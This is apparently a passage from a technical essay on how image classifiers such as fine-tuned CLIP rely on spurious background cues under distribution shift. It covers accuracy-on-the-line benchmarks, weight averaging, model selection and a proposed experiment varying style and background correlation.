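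$$\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}=(1-r)\,a+r\,b,\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}=(1-r)\,a+r\,b'$$

Better shape recognition (a higher a) raises both accuracies. This is one reason for the usual pattern, since larger networks and longer training tend to improve recognition of nearly everything. Greater reliance on the background can also raise both. With a = 0.75, b = 0.95 and b′ = 0.85, increasing r from 0 to 0.4 raises reference accuracy from 75% to 83% and shifted accuracy from 75% to 79%, so the model scores higher on both tests by using a shortcut. If b′ is 0.5 instead, the same increase in r lowers shifted accuracy from 75% to 65%.

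A test set therefore penalises this shortcut only if the background is less reliable there than the shape (b′ < a). It isn't enough for the background to be less reliable than it was in training.

### The dispute over accuracy on the line

Some researchers have taken these lines as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the test sets instead. They derived the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and proved that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They call a test set misspecified for this purpose if accuracies on it still follow the line, and found that most of the leading test sets have this problem.

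Three of the four researchers had described the condition in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The correlation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse, or weaken enough, in the test data. Requiring b′ to be less than a is a simple case of this.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Test images from a second hospital that treats patients the same way would show the same tubes, so the model would seem robust. But it would miss collapsed lungs in patients not yet treated.

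One reply is that a correlation that holds across the test data as a whole isn't spurious. If grass indicates cows nearly everywhere, a model should use it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answer in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a cue can help on average while harming an identifiable group. To find such groups, they trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure, OODSelect, to search for images on which models with higher reference accuracy did worse. They checked the chosen images with models not used in the search.

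| Dataset | Correlation, all test images | Largest share of images with a clearly negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.86 | 77% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.89 | 25% |
| PACS (tested on sketches) | 0.81 | 6% |

"Clearly negative" here means a correlation of about −0.3 or below. A smaller group of about 1,000 images from Terra Incognita reached −0.77.

The negative correlations are more than an accident of selection, although a search for them will tend to find some. They held when the models used for checking had entirely different architectures from those used in the search. Mislabelled images could also produce negative correlations, because a better model would more often predict the true class and be marked wrong. But the images that models most often got wrong, which should include many mislabelled ones, gave correlations near zero.

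The comparison with unfamiliar images is the most useful one here. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues picked the test images farthest from the training images in CLIP's embedding space, the correlations were often positive, and sometimes stronger than for random images, so being unlike the training data was evidently not enough to make better models do worse. But the selected Terra Incognita images don't isolate a shortcut either, because they include half-hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded ones show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The models may have relied on daylight, or infrared photographs may be a new domain.

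Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the reversal. Their accuracy on the selected images rose with their reference accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because these models had not trained specifically on either set, or may have seen both during pretraining. The result would fit the idea that the reversal comes from shortcuts in the training set. Testing CLIP on these images before and after fine-tuning would be a simple way to check this.

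For fine-tuned CLIP, the lines matter less than this dispute suggests, because fine-tuning often raises CLIP's ImageNet accuracy while lowering its average accuracy on the shifted sets. A shift that reveals shortcuts breaks the line, but feature distortion can also break it without any spurious features. The opposite changes in accuracy therefore don't establish that the ImageNet variants test for spurious features.

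Replacing these test sets with ones designed around spurious correlations has its own problems. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that such benchmarks differ substantially in which methods they rank best, and that some do not measure robustness meaningfully.

### Adding weight averaging to DRM

Combining a suppression method with a preservation method gives a partial test. DRM trains CLIP to use core features, while WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. If DRM and WiSE-FT mainly repair the same damage, DRM's lead over FLYP should shrink once the DRM and FLYP models have each been averaged with the original CLIP, but the lead should remain if DRM repairs something that averaging cannot. The table gives the lead under distribution shift in points, calculated from the results of Li and colleagues.

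| CLIP model | ImageNet, not averaged | ImageNet, averaged | iWildCam, not averaged | iWildCam, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 4.7 |

The results for ViT-B/16 suggest that fine-tuning does different damage on the two datasets. Averaging removes most of the difference between FLYP and DRM on ImageNet, as expected if the main problem were lost knowledge, but almost none of it on iWildCam, as expected if the model had learned the background at each camera. ViT-L/14 shows a similar but weaker pattern. The largest model does not show it: with averaging, DRM's lead grows slightly on ImageNet and shrinks on iWildCam.

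Another explanation is that zero-shot CLIP is weak on wildlife photographs, so averaging can restore little knowledge there, whatever went wrong in fine-tuning. FMoW helps separate these explanations because CLIP is also weak there, but the shift does not obviously reverse a shortcut. DRM's lead on FMoW also hardly shrinks, from 4.6 points to 4.1, which favours the explanation based on CLIP's weakness.

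Another problem is that Li and colleagues chose the mixture by its accuracy on reference data, which can result in hardly any averaging when the original model is weak. The even mix that Wortsman and colleagues used might close more of the gap between FLYP and DRM.

DRM also changes more than the features, because it mixes two classifiers at test time. Using only the class-name classifier would reduce its 7.3-point lead on iWildCam with ViT-L/14 by 4.1 points, so a lead that survives weight averaging could come partly from mixing classifiers. A better test would use a task that CLIP already does well but that has a strong shortcut, and would report results for the full range of weight mixtures, from all-original to all-fine-tuned.

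### Choosing a model without seeing the shift

Choosing settings by reference accuracy can hide the effect that a comparison is meant to detect. The choice is harmless if accuracy under shift rises linearly with reference accuracy, because the best model on reference data is then also the best under shift. Otherwise, it favours whichever model relies most on the shortcut. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* that, in that case, studies which select models this way will miss the best ones under shift and won't notice that the two accuracies conflict.

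DRM shows both outcomes. The weight λ controls how much the model learns from CLIP's soft labels, and λ = 0 gives plain FLYP.

| λ | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted | ImageNet, reference | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.0 | 41.9 | 82.6 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 59.1 | 47.3 | 81.5 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 49.2 | 82.0 | 63.2 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 81.7 | 63.3 |

These results are for ViT-L/14 on iWildCam and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. On iWildCam, the setting with the best reference score also performs best under shift. On ImageNet, reference accuracy is highest at λ = 0, so anyone who chose λ by reference accuracy and included 0 would have rejected DRM and lost three points under shift. Li and colleagues searched only from 1 to 5, where reference accuracy is a good guide to performance under shift.

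For coloured digits and CelebA, Ye and colleagues selected models using data from the test domain. They argued that when a spurious correlation is strong, very high accuracy in training often means low accuracy elsewhere. Selecting models this way gives each method its best chance, but in practice nobody has labelled data from a shift that hasn't happened. It also hides the weakness of methods that work only with the right settings. Reporting results for models selected with and without test-domain data would show how much of a method's advantage depends on information its users won't have.

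### Ranking models by the cues they use

In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (October 2026), Mohammad and Younis replace the single accuracy figure with separate measurements of how often a model errs on ordinary data and how much each cue can mislead it. They work with vision-language models that answer yes/no questions such as "is there a fork?". If the image shows a kitchen with no fork, a model that relies on context may still answer yes.

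To measure this reliance, they erase the object from a photograph, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask whether it is there. They then subtract the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture, which allows for flaws in the editing and a general tendency to answer yes. If R_{f,j} is the reliance of model f on cue j, and d_j the share of questions in the new domain on which that cue misleads, the predicted error is

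$$\hat E_f=E_f+\sum_j R_{f,j}\,d_j$$

where E_f is the error on ordinary data. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 0.4, and model B has 15% and 0.1. Model A is better until the cue misleads on one question in six. If it misleads on half of them, A's predicted error is 30% and B's is 20%. Neither model is the more robust one in general.

After calibration on 650 to 1,200 labelled images, a detector estimates d_j from unlabelled ones, so no candidate has to run on the new domain. On new images from Objects365 and OpenImages, where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by this method instead of by ordinary error lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. Mohammad and Younis predicted an improvement on a third collection, COCO, but the method produced none.

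The CueDial benchmark varies the share of misleading questions from 0 to 50% while keeping the numbers of yes and no answers equal. As that share changes, a model's expected error follows a straight line whose slope reflects the model's response to the cue. Shifted test sets for CLIP usually provide only one point on such a line.

Mohammad and Younis's way of measuring reliance could help to tell a new shortcut from damaged shape features, although they did not study fine-tuned CLIP classifiers. Erasing the dog from a photograph of a husky removes the effect of its shape, so if fine-tuning makes the model respond more strongly to the empty snow, the model has learned to use the background more. The measurement has to be repeated for every suspected cue, because the models that relied heavily on context were not generally the ones that relied heavily on written text.

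### Varying domain and correlation separately

The paired images of digits and photographs tested shortcuts in a pretrained network, and CounterAnimal tests backgrounds in natural photographs, but neither varies image style and background correlation independently during CLIP fine-tuning. An experiment could do this by pasting cut-out animals onto two kinds of background, then using software to make a drawing of each collage, alongside the original, that keeps both the animal and the scene. The classes should be ones that CLIP recognises well in both styles and whose names people use in captions, such as ducks and sparrows, to avoid CLIP's apparent bias towards "landbird".

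Researchers would fine-tune CLIP on either photographs alone or an equal mixture of photographs and drawings. Within each condition, the background would match the animal's usual surroundings in 50%, 80%, 95% or 100% of the images. All eight training sets would have the same size and equally many animals of each class. The test would cover photographs and drawings, each with matching and mismatched backgrounds, and report the four accuracies separately. The explanations predict different losses relative to zero-shot CLIP:

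| Fine-tuning images | If only lost domain knowledge matters | If only spurious features matter |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 50% matching | Losses on drawings | No losses |
| Photographs, 95% matching | The same losses on drawings | Losses on mismatched backgrounds in both styles |
| Both styles, 50% matching | No losses | No losses |
| Both styles, 95% matching | No losses | Losses on mismatched backgrounds in both styles |

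If the model is fine-tuned on photographs in which 50% of the backgrounds match the label, the background cannot predict the label, so the accuracy lost on drawings would measure domain damage. To measure the shortcut, let g(c) be the accuracy on photographs with matching backgrounds minus the accuracy on photographs with mismatched ones, after training on a set in which a proportion c of the backgrounds match. The increase g(c) − g(50%) would measure how much the correlation adds to this gap. If both processes occur, drawings with mismatched backgrounds would show whether they make each other worse. For example, a model whose features for drawn ducks have deteriorated might rely on the drawn pond instead.

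Both backgrounds have to appear in every training and test set. When Ye and colleagues varied the two shifts in coloured digits, more diversity shift limited how much correlation shift was possible, because a colour's link to the label cannot change between sets if the colour is missing from one of them. The tests also need a range of correlation strengths, since a single moderate level could make every suppression method look useless. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special training methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme.

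To help distinguish reliance from damage, one could also measure how the models respond to backgrounds with the animal erased and how accurate they are after their last layer is retrained on balanced images.

The same eight training sets could then be used to compare methods. WiSE-FT should recover accuracy on drawings, but it should help with mismatched backgrounds only to the extent that zero-shot CLIP handles them well. StarFT with background captions should help mostly when the correlation is high. If it helps just as much on drawings after training with balanced backgrounds, its benefit there comes from imitating CLIP. Each method would need to be run with several learning rates and random seeds, and its results reported under both reference-based and balanced selection. Because collages and software-made drawings have their own artefacts, a final check should use a smaller set of natural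 photographs and human drawings, sorted by background.
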